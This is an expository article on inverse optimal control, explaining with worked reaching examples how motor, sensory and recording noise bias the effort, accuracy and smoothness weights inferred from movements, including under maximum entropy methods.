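# How motor noise and measurement error distort the costs inferred by continuous inverse optimal control

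## What inverse optimal control infers, and where noise enters

Inverse optimal control is a family of methods that use recordings of a movement to infer the costs it minimises. Typical candidate costs are effort, jerkiness and the distance by which the movement misses its target. Engineers, biomechanists and neuroscientists apply these methods to people, animals and machines. The *demonstrator* is whoever or whatever moves, and the *analyst* is the person or program that infers the costs. Inverse reinforcement learning, a neighbouring field, infers rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.

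Most research on movement has worked in the opposite direction, by guessing a cost function, computing the best movement under it and comparing the result with what people do. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, review several such guesses about arm movements, including smooth hand paths and smooth joint torques. They note that the field still struggles to find a single cost function that covers a wide range of movements. On the narrower question of which muscles the body chooses for a task, Hamilton, Jones and Wolpert (2004), in *The scaling of motor noise with muscle strength and motor unit number*, remarked that the rival cost functions were mathematically similar and that none had proved clearly superior. Inverse optimal control estimates the cost function from observed movements instead of guessing it.

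The inferred costs can only be as accurate as the model of the body used to infer them. Muscles do not carry out commands exactly, people misjudge where their hands and targets are, and cameras add measurement error. If the model omits these errors, the analyst can only attribute their effects to the costs.

### From costs to movement, and back

The forward problem is to find the best movement when the costs are known. It requires a description of how the body responds to commands (the *dynamics*), a list of quantities that contribute to the cost, such as squared distance from the target or squared command (the *features*), and a number for each feature that sets how much it counts (the *cost weights*). The total cost is the weighted sum of the features over the whole movement, and the optimal command minimizes it.

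The best-understood case is the linear-quadratic model. The state x (say, the position and velocity of a hand) changes from one moment to the next according to

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t),

where u is the command, A describes what the state does when left alone and B describes what the command adds. The cost at each moment is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, with the weights on the state in the matrix Q and the weights on the command in R. Todorov (2005), in *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation Methods Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Sensorimotor System*, sets out the standard solution. The optimal command is u = −L·x, and the *feedback gain* L, which fixes how strongly the command responds to the state, is

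L(t) = (R + BᵀS(t+1)B)⁻¹ BᵀS(t+1)A.

The matrix S measures the cost remaining from any given state. At the end of the movement it equals the final Q, and a backward recursion, S(t) = Q(t) + AᵀS(t+1)(A − B·L(t)), gives its earlier values. A large R makes L small, so a demonstrator who dislikes effort responds weakly.

A reach with a single step shows the whole mechanism. The hand starts at 0, the target is at 1, and one command u carries the hand to x = u. The cost is

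q(x − 1)² + r·u²,

with an accuracy weight q = 1 and an effort weight r = 0.25. Staying put costs 1. Going all the way to the target costs 0.25, all of it effort. The best command lies at q/(q + r) = 0.8, where the miss costs 0.04 and the effort 0.16, for a total of 0.20. The demonstrator stops a fifth of the way short because the last stretch would cost more effort than it saves in accuracy. With the remaining distance to the target as the state, 0.8 is also the feedback gain: the hand covers 80 per cent of whatever distance it has to go.

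The inverse problem takes the movement as given and looks for the weights. At the optimum the slope of the cost is zero, so 2q(u − 1) + 2r·u = 0. Solving this equation for u gives the forward answer, and solving it for the weights gives

r/q = (1 − u)/u.

An observed reach of 0.8 gives r = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, the true value. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the reach, since 0.75 would give 0.33 and 0.85 would give 0.18. The undershoot is the analyst's only evidence about effort here, so anything else that shortens the reach, or makes it look shorter, raises the inferred r.

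As Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021) point out in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, an analyst studying a human demonstrator can observe only the trajectory, not the commands, the gain or the person's own sense of where the hand is. In their examples, they take the dynamics and noise as known and infer the cost weights, reasoning that the cost function is usually what researchers understand least about an experiment.

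### Weights come only as ratios

With q = 4 and r = 1, the best reach is again 4/5 = 0.8. Likewise, in the full linear-quadratic model, multiplying Q and R by any positive number c leaves the gain L unchanged. The final S equals the final Q, so it grows by the factor c, and the recursion passes that factor back to every earlier S. In the formula for L, the c in BᵀSA then cancels against the c in the inverse. Movements therefore can't reveal the absolute size of the weights. Setting all the weights to zero even makes every movement optimal, so the analyst has to fix one weight by convention, here q = 1.

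Noise does not lift this restriction as long as the demonstrator minimises expected cost, because multiplying every outcome's cost by c does not change which behaviour has the lowest expected cost. In the maximum entropy model, however, a trajectory's probability falls exponentially with its cost. Larger weights therefore make trajectories cluster more tightly around the best movement, so the overall scale can be inferred from the scatter.

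Ratios of cost weights can be ambiguous too. Suppose the demonstrator's cost also includes a term s·x² that penalizes distance from the starting point. Without noise, x equals u, so a reach of 0.8 determines only the sum r + s = 0.25. An analyst who omits this term will attribute all 0.25 to effort. If features always rise and fall together in the recorded movements, no number of recordings can separate their weights.

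### One reach, from intention to data file

Suppose the target is at 1 but the demonstrator sees it at 0.95. Treating that position as correct, the demonstrator sends a command of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The muscles overshoot the command by 0.03, so the hand stops at 0.79. The camera misplaces the hand by 0.02 and records it at 0.77. The analyst then computes an effort weight of 0.23/0.77, or about 0.30, which is a fifth too high, although the demonstrator's costs have not changed.

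The misjudged target is an instance of *sensory noise*, error in the demonstrator's perception of the body and the target. It changes the real movement through the command. The demonstrator cannot know the error in any single glance but can learn how unreliable the senses are and rely on them accordingly. The standard model of this is the Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from the last command and then corrects the prediction with the new sensory reading, giving noisier readings less weight. Sensory noise carries over to later moments because a wrong estimate affects the next estimate and the next command. Todorov also adds noise to the estimate itself. Without it, a viewer in his model could eventually learn the exact position of a stationary object seen in the corner of the eye, which contradicts experiments.

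The 0.03 that the muscles added is *execution noise*, random error between the command sent and the movement made. It changes the real movement and everything after it. In a reach with a second step, the hand would start from 0.79 and the next command would have to deal with the real remaining gap of 0.21. The demonstrator can anticipate the noise's typical size, but whether this changes the plan depends on the kind of noise. If its variance is a constant σ², the expected cost of the reach becomes q(u − 1)² + qσ² + r·u². The extra term does not contain u, so the best command is still 0.8. More generally, the gain in the LQG model (the linear-quadratic model with additive Gaussian noise and imperfect sensing) is known not to depend on the noise. With *signal-dependent noise*, whose standard deviation grows in proportion to the command, the best command does depend on the noise, because a larger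 command brings a larger expected miss.

*Recording noise*, here the camera's error of 0.02, does not affect the real movement. The demonstrator has no reason to anticipate it, and a second step would still begin from 0.79. The analyst's data, however, would pair the recorded 0.77 with a next command that responded to a different position. A regression of commands on recorded states then has error in its explanatory variable, which statisticians call errors-in-variables.

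The phrase "observation noise" has two meanings in this literature. Schultheis and colleagues, like Todorov, use it for noise in what the demonstrator observes, and they model the experimenter's tracking error separately. Other papers use it for error in the analyst's recordings. Only the first kind affects the movement itself, so a method that corrects for "observation noise" may not correct for the kind a reader has in mind.

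Some errors arise in planning, between perception and command. Van Beers (2009) separates random planning noise from systematic error, in which the brain turns the intended target into a slightly wrong command every time. If the systematic error makes a person stop short by the same amount on each reach, we cannot distinguish it from a dislike of effort in a single-target experiment, however much data we collect.

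Random errors distort the inferred ratio less, at least in this simplest case. If all three have zero mean and none affects the plan, the average of many recorded reaches approaches 0.8, and inverting that average gives 0.25. Inverting each reach first and then averaging the ratios gives a slightly high result. For example, equal numbers of reaches at 0.75 and 0.85 give a mean ratio of 0.255, because the ratio rises more when a reach falls short of 0.8 than it drops when a reach goes past 0.8 by the same distance. Larger distortions arise when the noise affects the plan, or when the analyst treats scatter as information about preferences.

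### How motor noise grows with the command

The idea that stronger commands bring larger errors goes back at least to *Motor-output variability* (Schmidt, Zelaznik, Hawkins and colleagues, 1979), which presented a theory of the accuracy of rapid movements and tests of it on single aiming movements, back-and-forth movements and rapid timing tasks. As Hamilton and colleagues summarise it, Schmidt and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a person's force rises linearly with the force.

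Jones, Hamilton and Wolpert (2002), in *Sources of Signal-Dependent Noise During Isometric Force Production*, measured how force variability grows with mean force in the muscle that extends the tip of the thumb. Five adults pushed against a fixed force sensor at six levels between roughly 20 and 70 per cent of their maximum, holding each level for four seconds without seeing the result. On logarithmic axes, the standard deviation rose with the mean force at an average slope of 1.05, where 1 means strict proportion and 0.5 would mean growth with the square root. Extrapolated to maximum force, the standard deviation averaged 2.34 per cent of that maximum, or about 0.3 newtons for the average maximum of 12.7 newtons.

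When electrical pulses drove the same muscle instead of voluntary effort, the fluctuations stayed roughly constant across forces and extrapolated to only 0.40 per cent at maximum force, so the muscle tissue was evidently not the source of the growth with force seen in voluntary contractions. Using simulations, the same group traced that growth to the order in which the nervous system recruits motor units (a motor neuron and the muscle fibres it drives), with small ones first and powerful ones last. The proportional growth disappeared when the order was random or reversed.

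Only five people were tested, and their slopes ranged from 0.62 to 1.86, so strict proportionality describes the average better than it describes any one person's thumb. Jones and colleagues also removed slow drift before computing the standard deviation, so their figure covers only fast fluctuations during a steady push. The error from one reach to the next may well be larger.

Hamilton and colleagues extended the measurements to the finger, wrist and elbow in six adults.

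| Joint | Standard deviation of torque, as a share of mean torque (one participant) |
|---|---|
| Thumb | 3.3% |
| First finger | 2.2% |
| Wrist | 1.3% |
| Elbow | 0.5% |

Across all six people, noise as a share of force rose on average 3.5-fold from elbow to thumb. Stronger muscles have more motor units, and in the group's simulations the noise was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Noise also isn't proportional to force at very low forces, where relative noise rises.

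These differences matter when an analyst treats the noise as known. Schultheis and colleagues defend doing so on the grounds that researchers often have quite accurate models of their subjects' noise. That may be true for an average subject, but noise at maximum force varied more than fivefold (0.86 to 4.54 per cent) across the five thumbs that Jones and colleagues measured. If the analyst uses a noise value from the wrong person or joint, the inferred effort weight can shift to compensate for the error.

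Models of whole movements often assume far more noise than this. Todorov simulated a 10-centimetre reach lasting about 0.3 seconds, with noise redrawn every 10 milliseconds and a standard deviation of half the command. The model muscle smooths out most of this noise, but under a steady command the remaining force fluctuation still works out at about 13 per cent, several times the thumb's. The noise level is a modelling choice, not a measurement. The same simulations give better support for the assumption that noise grows with the command. With growing noise, quicker reaches were less accurate, as they are in people. When Todorov substituted constant noise of similar average size, the trend reversed.

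Van Beers, Haggard and Wolpert (2004), in *The role of execution noise in movement variability*, found that execution noise could account for the scatter in their reaching experiments, but planning noise could not. They needed three components of execution noise: noise that grows with the command, noise that does not, and noise in the command's duration. A model with only proportional noise is therefore a simplification. When primates follow a moving target with their eyes, however, nearly 92 per cent of the variance in the eye's path comes from errors in sensory estimates of the target's motion, according to *A sensory source for motor variation*. The balance between sensory and execution noise evidently varies with the task, so an analyst cannot assume that the balance found in reaching holds for eye movements.

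### Four routes from noise to cost

Each kind of noise can affect the inferred weights. Execution noise can do so in two ways, because it influences both the movement the demonstrator plans and the movement that results.

| Route | What happens | What an analyst who ignores the noise may report |
|---|---|---|
| Through the plan | Expecting larger commands to bring larger errors, the demonstrator sends smaller ones | A stronger dislike of effort than the demonstrator has |
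| Through the spread of actions | Repeated reaches scatter around the intended one | Weak preferences, as if the demonstrator hardly cared where the hand ended up |
| Through misperception | The demonstrator acts on a mistaken or cautious estimate of the state | Reluctance to correct errors |
| Through the recording | The file holds positions that the hand never occupied | Weights that depend on the quality of the instruments |

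## How anticipated motor noise looks like a dislike of effort

Muscular error grows roughly in proportion to the motor command, so a demonstrator who expects the error has two reasons to use smaller commands. They take less effort and are more accurate. An analyst whose model omits motor noise attributes the smaller commands to effort alone, so the inferred effort weight is too high.

### The one-step reach with noisy muscles

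In the reach from 0 to a target at 1, with accuracy weight q = 1 and effort weight r = 0.25, let the muscles multiply the command by a random factor:

x = u(1 + σε),

where ε is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise level σ is the size of the typical error as a share of the command. The hand still lands at u on average, but its variance is σ²u², and this adds to the squared miss. The expected cost is therefore

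q(u − 1)² + qσ²u² + r·u² = q(u − 1)² + (r + qσ²)u².

The noise penalty and the effort penalty both multiply the squared command, so they merge into one number. Setting the slope to zero gives the best command,

u = q/(q(1 + σ²) + r).

An analyst who assumes that the hand goes exactly where it is sent applies the noise-free rule, r/q = (1 − u)/u, and infers an effort weight of r + qσ². A demonstrator without motor noise would send the same command if their effort weight were exactly r + qσ².

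| Noise level σ | Best command | Effort weight the analyst reports | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.25 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.794 | 0.26 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 0.775 | 0.29 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.746 | 0.34 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.50 | 100% |

The reported weight depends on the square of the noise level, so a little noise barely changes it. At the roughly 2.3 per cent that Jones and colleagues measured in the thumb, the reported weight would be 0.2505. Even at σ = 0.1, the best command is only 0.006 smaller than the noise-free one, and an analyst would need about 600 recorded reaches to bring the standard error of the average command down to half that difference. At σ = 0.3, where the difference is larger, about 70 reaches would be enough.

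These percentages depend on how much the demonstrator minds effort. The noise adds the same amount, qσ², to any effort weight, so it distorts small weights most proportionally. With σ = 0.3, a demonstrator whose true weight is 0.01 appears to have a weight of 0.10, and one who does not mind effort appears to have a weight of 0.09. Two people with identical cost functions, one with σ = 0.1 and the other with σ = 0.3, would appear to have weights of 0.26 and 0.34, and the analyst might well conclude that the second dislikes effort more.

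Varying the target's distance doesn't help distinguish motor noise from a stronger dislike of effort. For a target at distance d, the best command is d times the command above, so the average reach falls short by the same fraction at every distance, as it would with a stronger dislike of effort. The scatter of the reaches can distinguish the two, because its standard deviation is σ times the average reach. An estimator that models the motor noise can use this, provided that the scatter comes from the muscles and not from the camera or the eyes.

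The effect does not depend on the bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution that most of these models assume. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) models single actions whose outcomes follow a log-normal distribution, which is skewed towards large values and widens as the intended action grows. In that model, a demonstrator who sees the target exactly and is penalized only for squared error should on average cover a fraction exp(−σ²) of the distance to the target. For σ = 0.3 this fraction is 0.914, close to the 0.917 given by the formula above with r = 0.

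### The noise term in the feedback gain

Todorov's 2005 model extends the one-step result to movements with many steps, in which the demonstrator also senses the state imperfectly. The state changes according to

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + ξ(t) + Σᵢ εᵢ(t)·Cᵢ·u(t).

The first two terms are the familiar dynamics. The vector ξ is additive noise, whose size does not depend on the command. Each matrix Cᵢ specifies how one source of signal-dependent noise turns the command into an error in the state, and each εᵢ is a fresh random number with mean 0 and variance 1. If the noise acts on the command itself, the only matrix is C = σB.

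As before, the optimal command is a gain times the state, except that the demonstrator has to use an estimate of the state. Todorov derives the gain as

L(t) = (R + BᵀSˣ(t+1)B + Σᵢ Cᵢᵀ(Sˣ(t+1) + Sᵉ(t+1))Cᵢ)⁻¹ BᵀSˣ(t+1)A.

Here Sˣ plays the role that S has in the noise-free formula, and Sᵉ measures the additional future cost caused by the demonstrator's errors in estimating the state. The product BᵀSˣA, outside the inverse, expresses how much a command can reduce future cost. The terms inside the inverse all make the command smaller, and BᵀSˣB is one of them because too large a command pushes the state past where it should be.

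The last term inside the inverse comes from the noise. A command u produces a random error C·u·ε in the state. Squaring that error, weighting it by Sˣ and averaging gives an expected cost of uᵀCᵀSˣCu. The demonstrator does not notice the error at once, so the estimate of the state is wrong by the same amount, which adds an expected cost of uᵀCᵀSᵉCu. The effort cost is uᵀRu. All three costs are quadratic in u, so their matrices affect the optimal command only through the sum R + ΣCᵀ(Sˣ + Sᵉ)C. Observing the gain at a single moment therefore cannot separate the effort cost from the costs of noise.

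For one fully observed step, Sˣ = q, the Sᵉ term drops out, and C has size σ. The gain is then q/(r + q + qσ²), which matches the best command found above.

In *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, Todorov and Jordan show that the optimal command still depends on the effort matrix plus a noise term in many problems outside the linear-quadratic model. The dynamics may be nonlinear and the cost of the state may take any form, as long as effort is quadratic and the noise is proportional to the command. The noise term contains the curvature of the cost still to come, so its size can differ from one posture to another.

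### Why additive noise leaves the average movement alone

Additive noise, by contrast, adds the same expected cost whatever the command, so it doesn't change the gain, whether the reach takes one step or many.

In *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models*, Karg, Stoll and colleagues (2022) derive how the average state and the average estimate evolve together. Purely additive noise changes only how the demonstrator filters sensory information. If the demonstrator's initial estimate is right on average, it stays right on average, and the filter doesn't affect the average trajectory. That trajectory then depends only on the cost weights and the dynamics. Additive noise in the muscles or the senses will therefore not mislead an analyst who fits a noise-free linear-quadratic model to the average of many recorded movements.

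With signal-dependent noise, the average movement follows the same equations, but the gain in them now depends on the noise. Karg and colleagues conclude that explaining even the average movement requires identifying the noise. Averaging over more reaches won't remove the bias, because the noise shifts the average itself.

Additive noise leaves the average movement unchanged only if the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic. Karg and colleagues note that it can shift the average when the dynamics are nonlinear, as in a jointed arm. Asymmetric costs have a similar effect. Straub and colleagues study a cost that penalizes overshooting more than undershooting, or the reverse. A demonstrator penalized more for overshooting should aim short of the target whenever the outcome is uncertain, whatever the kind of noise.

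### A penalty that varies over the movement

The noise penalty changes from step to step because Sˣ and Sᵉ do. If it were constant, an analyst who ignored it would at least recover a movement model that fits, though with an effort weight that was too high.

In a reach with two commands, the noise penalty is smaller for the first command than for the last. Suppose the demonstrator sees exactly where the hand is after the first command, and the cost includes the effort of both commands and the final miss, with q = 1, r = 0.25 and σ = 0.3. The last command is the one-step problem again. It covers 0.746 of the remaining distance, and each unit of squared distance remaining before it adds 0.254 to the expected cost. That 0.254 replaces q when the demonstrator chooses the first command, so the noise penalty is 0.09 × 0.254 = 0.023 for the first command and 0.09 for the last. The first gain is 0.254/(0.25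 + 0.254 + 0.023) = 0.482.

Without motor noise, the demonstrator would send two equal commands of 0.444. With noise, the first command rises to 0.482 and the second falls to 0.387 on average. The demonstrator shifts work to the first command because only errors in that command can be corrected later.

An analyst who assumes a noise-free model with a constant effort weight r′ expects a first gain of 1/(2 + r′) and a last gain of 1/(1 + r′). The last gain implies r′ = 0.34, while the first implies r′ = 0.075, well below the true value of 0.25. No single weight fits both gains. Fitting the two average commands by least squares gives r′ of about 0.30, which predicts equal commands, but the recorded commands are unequal.

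The analyst might add a feature, such as the squared distance from the target halfway through the movement. The fit becomes perfect, with an effort weight of 0.34 and a weight of 0.06 on the new feature. The demonstrator appears to be in a hurry, although the true costs don't depend on where the hand is halfway. A good fit doesn't show that the weights are right, because the fitting procedure gives weight to any feature that can compensate for the misfit.

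Ignoring signal-dependent noise can greatly distort the costs inferred from a full model of a reach. Schultheis and colleagues simulated single-joint reaches with this noise and tried to recover three weights, on effort, final velocity and final force. The error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 0.027 when the inference included the signal-dependent noise and 1.766 when it left that noise out. If the logarithms are natural, a typical estimate was then wrong by a factor of nearly six. When the inference instead assumed additive noise with the same average size as the real noise, the error was 0.702, or a factor of about two. The additive model was still badly wrong even though it had roughly the right amount of scatter. It left out the effect of the noise on the plan and the change in the noise's size during the movement. The error figures do not show whether the effort weight came out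 too high or too low, and the data came from the same model that the successful method assumed.

Todorov's simulations suggest that the stopping point is a poor place to look for the effect of motor noise. He found that raising either the effort weight or the noise level made the simulated hand stop short, but that the effort weight did so much more. The two-step reach partly explains this. Feedback lets the demonstrator correct early errors, so noise of 0.3 raises the average undershoot only from 0.111 to 0.131, compared with 0.200 to 0.254 in the one-step reach. Still, effort weights and noise levels have no common unit, so "much more" depends on how much each is increased.

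### Smooth movement without a preference for smoothness

Effort is not the only preference that anticipated noise can imitate. When people reach for something, the speed of the hand typically rises and falls in a smooth, roughly symmetrical bell. Flash and Hogan (1985), in *The coordination of arm movements*, explained this with an explicit preference. In their model, the arm follows the trajectory that does best on a measure of performance, and that measure penalises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. For a straight reach over a distance d that starts and ends at rest, the least jerky movement is

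x = d(10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵),

where τ runs from 0 to 1 over the movement. Its speed is a symmetrical bell with a peak 1.875 times the average. The model reproduced the details of planar arm movements well, and for an analyst doing inverse optimal control it makes squared jerk an obvious feature to include.

In 1998 Harris and Wolpert offered a different explanation, the *minimum-variance theory*. It assumes that motor commands carry noise in proportion to their size, and that the demonstrator chooses a sequence of commands that brings the eye or hand to the target on average, with as little variance as possible in the final position. The cost contains no term for smoothness or effort.

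Mathematically, though, the variance looks like a penalty on effort. In a linear model with independent noise at each moment, the variance of the final position is a sum of squared commands, each weighted by the square of how far a unit command at that moment moves the hand by the end of the movement. Minimising it discourages large commands, especially when they strongly affect where the hand stops. Abrupt changes of speed need large commands, so the best movement avoids them.

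The running example can be adapted to show how a smoothness weight arises from anticipated noise. Suppose that the demonstrator doesn't mind effort (r = 0) and sends two commands without looking in between. With perfect muscles, any two commands that add up to 1 would be equally good, even if one of them were zero. With σ = 0.3, a single command of 1 has a variance of 0.09, while two commands of 0.5 have a total variance of 0.045. The expected cost is lowest when both commands are 1/(2 + σ²) = 0.478. An analyst who ignores the noise might fit a weight s on smoothness, measured by the squared changes of speed at the start, in the middle and at the stop. The best movement would then be two equal commands of 1/(2 + s), so the analyst would find s = 0.09 and a perfect fit. An effort weight of 0.09 would fit just as well, and so would any mixture of the two weights that adds up to 0.09.

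Harris and Wolpert tested the idea on more realistic models. For a 10-degree jump of the eye (a saccade) lasting 50 milliseconds, they compared the minimum-variance commands with abrupt commands that push as hard as possible one way and then the other, reaching the target in the same time. The minimum-variance commands gave a smaller final variance and the symmetrical speed profile that real eyes show, while the abrupt ones gave a lopsided profile. For the arm, the theory produced a bell-shaped speed profile that barely changed when they doubled or halved the simulated arm's inertia, viscosity or muscle response times. It also reproduced Fitts's law, the finding that reaches to smaller or more distant targets take longer, whereas minimizing jerk alone makes no prediction about the effect of target size.

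The two theories also predict different shapes for long movements. Saccades longer than about 30 degrees have a prolonged deceleration. Minimum-variance commands reproduce this, whereas the minimum-jerk velocity curve is symmetrical at any length. An analyst who fits a jerk weight to short movements will see no problem, and may notice the mismatch only in long ones.

Todorov accepted that smoothness need not appear in the cost, but criticised the theory for planning every command in advance, which becomes increasingly wasteful in longer movements. His own model uses feedback throughout and penalises endpoint error, any velocity or force remaining at the end, and effort. It too produced realistic speed profiles without a jerk term. So a smoothness weight inferred from movements with bell-shaped speed profiles is weak evidence that people prefer smooth movement. Changing the noise would be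 a better test, because a real preference for smoothness would not change with it. In the two-command example, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the inferred smoothness weight from 0.09 to 0.25.

### Whether the demonstrator plans for the noise

All of this assumes that the demonstrator anticipates the noise. If not, the average reach stays at 0.8, so the analyst who ignores noise gets the right answer and the analyst who corrects for it gets the wrong one. With σ = 0.3 the correction subtracts 0.09 and leaves 0.16. With σ = 0.5 it subtracts 0.25, and the demonstrator seems not to mind effort at all. In general the reported weight is

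r + q(σ_d² − σ_a²),

where σ_d is the noise level that the demonstrator plans for and σ_a the level that the analyst assumes. The actual noise level does not appear in this expression. A person who overestimates their own clumsiness will look effort-averse even to an analyst who has measured the noise perfectly.

A good deal of evidence suggests that people plan for noise, though most of it is indirect. Their speed profiles and their trade-off between speed and accuracy are what one would expect if they anticipated signal-dependent noise. Schultheis and colleagues also point to work in which people re-optimise their movements as they learn how an unfamiliar environment behaves, which suggests that plans take account of the body's actual properties and not just habit.

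People also tend to leave errors uncorrected when they don't affect the task. Todorov and Jordan show that an optimal controller should do this, because needless corrections take effort and add noise. Either reason could explain the behavior, but in simulations that Todorov reports, the neglect of harmless errors depends on the noise level and weakens as the effort weight rises. If people's neglect behaves the same way, noise explains it better than effort does.

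It is hard to show that anticipated noise, rather than a dislike of effort, explains how people move, because the rival cost functions are similar and a good fit for one seldom rules out the others. Few experiments have tested whether people allow for their own variability by the right amount. *Cognitive control as a multivariate optimization problem* (2021), which reviews this literature in passing, is accordingly tentative, stating that actions appear to be constrained by a cost that depends on muscle force and "likely also endpoint noise".

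The incentive to plan for noise is also weak. At σ = 0.3, a demonstrator who ignores the noise and sends 0.8 has an expected cost of 0.2576, against 0.2537 for the best command. The difference is 1.5 per cent, too little for most people to notice from experience. At σ = 0.5 it is 8 per cent. This is a problem for the analyst, because the two commands at σ = 0.3 imply effort weights of 0.25 and 0.34 even though their expected costs are nearly equal.

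Straub and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have repeatedly disputed whether people act optimally. They argue that inverse methods don't need to assume it, because these methods find the beliefs and costs under which the behaviour would have been optimal. This is a fair defence of the method, but it weakens the interpretation of the result, since an "effort weight" may instead reflect a mistaken belief about noise or a rule of thumb.

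In their simulations, a prior belief that targets tend to be near can also explain why reaches stop short. When they tried to infer both this belief and a cost for overshooting from the same simulated reaches, the two estimates were strongly correlated, and fixing either one at its true value made the other more accurate. In another simulation, which replaced the overshoot cost with an effort cost, 45 reaches at each of two levels of visual uncertainty separated belief from cost better than 90 reaches at one level. This is because the belief influences reaches more when vision is poor, whereas the cost function stays the same.

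In reanalysed data from a bean-bag throwing task, one participant threw too far at near targets and not far enough at distant ones. Anticipating noise proportional to the command shortens every throw by the same fraction, as effort does in the running example, so neither can explain the overshoots. However, a belief that most targets lie at a middling distance can explain them. If a participant instead fell short by the same fraction at every distance, either noise or effort could be the cause, and separating them would require an experiment that changes one while holding the other fixed. Separating them can be much easier when the demonstrator is a machine, because the analyst may be able to read in the planner's code whether it allows for noise.

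## How maximum entropy methods turn unintended variability into preferences

Motor noise can distort the inferred weights even when the demonstrator does not plan for it, because it scatters the movements. Maximum entropy inverse optimal control, a widely used family of methods, treats this scatter as evidence about the costs, whereas averaging many reaches before inferring the weights discards it.

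### Where the exponential comes from

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, explain the reasoning. Suppose the analyst wants a cost function under which the best behaviour has the same average features as the recordings, such as the same average squared miss and the same average effort. When the demonstrator is noisy, usually no optimal behaviour meets this requirement, but many random behaviours do. The principle of maximum entropy selects the one that assumes the least beyond the matched averages, meaning the one with the greatest entropy (the average of −log P). If the dynamics contain no noise, the result is

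P(trajectory) = exp(−cost)/Z,

where Z, the normaliser, adds up exp(−cost) over all possible trajectories. The cost weights are the multipliers that enforce the matched averages, and fitting the formula to the recordings by maximum likelihood gives the same weights.

In a maximum entropy model, the randomness is whatever variation remains once the model's averages match the demonstrator's. The formula ties the size of that randomness to the costs, without considering motor or sensory noise. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) describes a demonstrator who acts more predictably when the stakes are high and more randomly when the options are about equally good. An analyst who uses this model to infer costs will therefore conclude from unpredictable movements that the stakes were low.

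### Scatter as a measure of curvature

In the linear-quadratic model the scatter has an exact formula. Let S again be the matrix of the cost remaining after the current step. The part of the future cost that depends on the command u, sent in state x, is

uᵀRu + (Ax + Bu)ᵀS(Ax + Bu) = (u + Lx)ᵀ(R + BᵀSB)(u + Lx) + terms without u,

where L is the usual feedback gain. The exponential of minus this expression is a Gaussian curve in u, with mean −Lx and

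covariance = ½(R + BᵀSB)⁻¹.

Integrating over u leaves a factor that doesn't depend on x, so the backward recursion for S stays the same and the average command is the ordinary optimal one. The matrix 2(R + BᵀSB) is the curvature of the cost, or how steeply the cost rises as the command moves away from the best one. The covariance is the inverse of this curvature, so measuring one gives the other. The ½ in the covariance disappears if the cost function has a ½ of its own.

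In the one-step reach the variance is 1/(2(q + r)). With q = 1 and r = 0.25 it is 0.4, so the model predicts reaches with a standard deviation of 0.63 around 0.8. Real reaches are much more consistent. If their standard deviation is 0.1, then q + r must be 50, and an average reach of 0.8 implies q = 40 and r = 10. If it is 0.2, the weights are 10 and 2.5. So if two people had the same costs but one was twice as noisy, the method would infer weights four times as large for the less noisy person.

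The same rule applies between directions, so if a hand scatters half as much sideways as forwards, the inferred cost has four times the curvature sideways. Differences in anatomy alone can produce this. With the noise levels that Hamilton and colleagues measured in one participant, the inferred cost would have about 44 times as much curvature for the elbow as for the thumb, given equal average torques.

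Some formulations multiply the entropy by an adjustable number, the temperature. *Maximum entropy optimal density control of discrete-time linear systems and Schrödinger bridges* (2022) shows that the optimal behaviour is then the ordinary linear-quadratic controller plus Gaussian noise whose covariance is proportional to the temperature. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) states that the temperature affects only that covariance, and that the behaviour becomes deterministic as the temperature falls to zero. Raising the temperature is equivalent to dividing all the cost weights by the same number, so recordings cannot be used to tell the two apart. Fitting the temperature can account for the overall amount of scatter but not its shape.

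### A two-step reach with scattered commands

In the one-step reach, the scatter affects only the overall size of the weights, because the average reach fixes their ratio. With a second command, the scatter distorts the ratio as well.

Let the hand move by two commands, x = u₁ + u₂, with cost

q(x − 1)² + r(u₁² + u₂²)

and a true ratio q/r = 4. The best plan is u₁ = u₂ = 4/9, which takes the hand to 0.889. The demonstrator sends both commands without looking in between, and each recorded command is the planned one plus independent noise with standard deviation s.

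The maximum entropy formula predicts more scatter in the difference between the commands, u₁ − u₂, than in their sum, u₁ + u₂. An error in the sum is penalized for both inaccuracy and effort, while an error that shifts work from one command to the other leaves the hand in the same place and is penalized only for effort. The predicted variances are 1/(r + 2q) for the sum and 1/r for the difference, so with q/r = 4 the difference should have nine times the variance of the sum.

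Independent noise makes them vary equally, and in this model only a demonstrator with q = 0 would produce such scatter. The average commands, however, still point to q/r = 4. Maximum likelihood settles in between. Write k = r/(r + 2q) for the fraction by which the fitted reach falls short, and k₀ = 1/9 for the true value. With unlimited data the estimate solves

3k² − 2(k₀ − s²)k − (2s² + k₀²) = 0.

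| Noise s | Accuracy weight q | Effort weight r | Ratio q/r | Average reach in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | very large | very large | 4.0 | 0.889 |
| 0.05 | 155 | 42 | 3.7 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 12 | 3.0 | 0.857 |
| 0.2 | 7.7 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 0.799 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.740 |

Both fitted weights fall as the noise grows, but the accuracy weight falls faster, so the demonstrator seems to care more about effort, relative to accuracy, than they really do. More recordings make the analyst more confident in the wrong ratio. At s = 0.1, a hundred reaches are typically about 230 times as likely under the fitted weights as under any weights with the true ratio. Using the scatter has made the estimate worse, because fitting a noise-free model to the average commands would have recovered the true ratio of 4 exactly.

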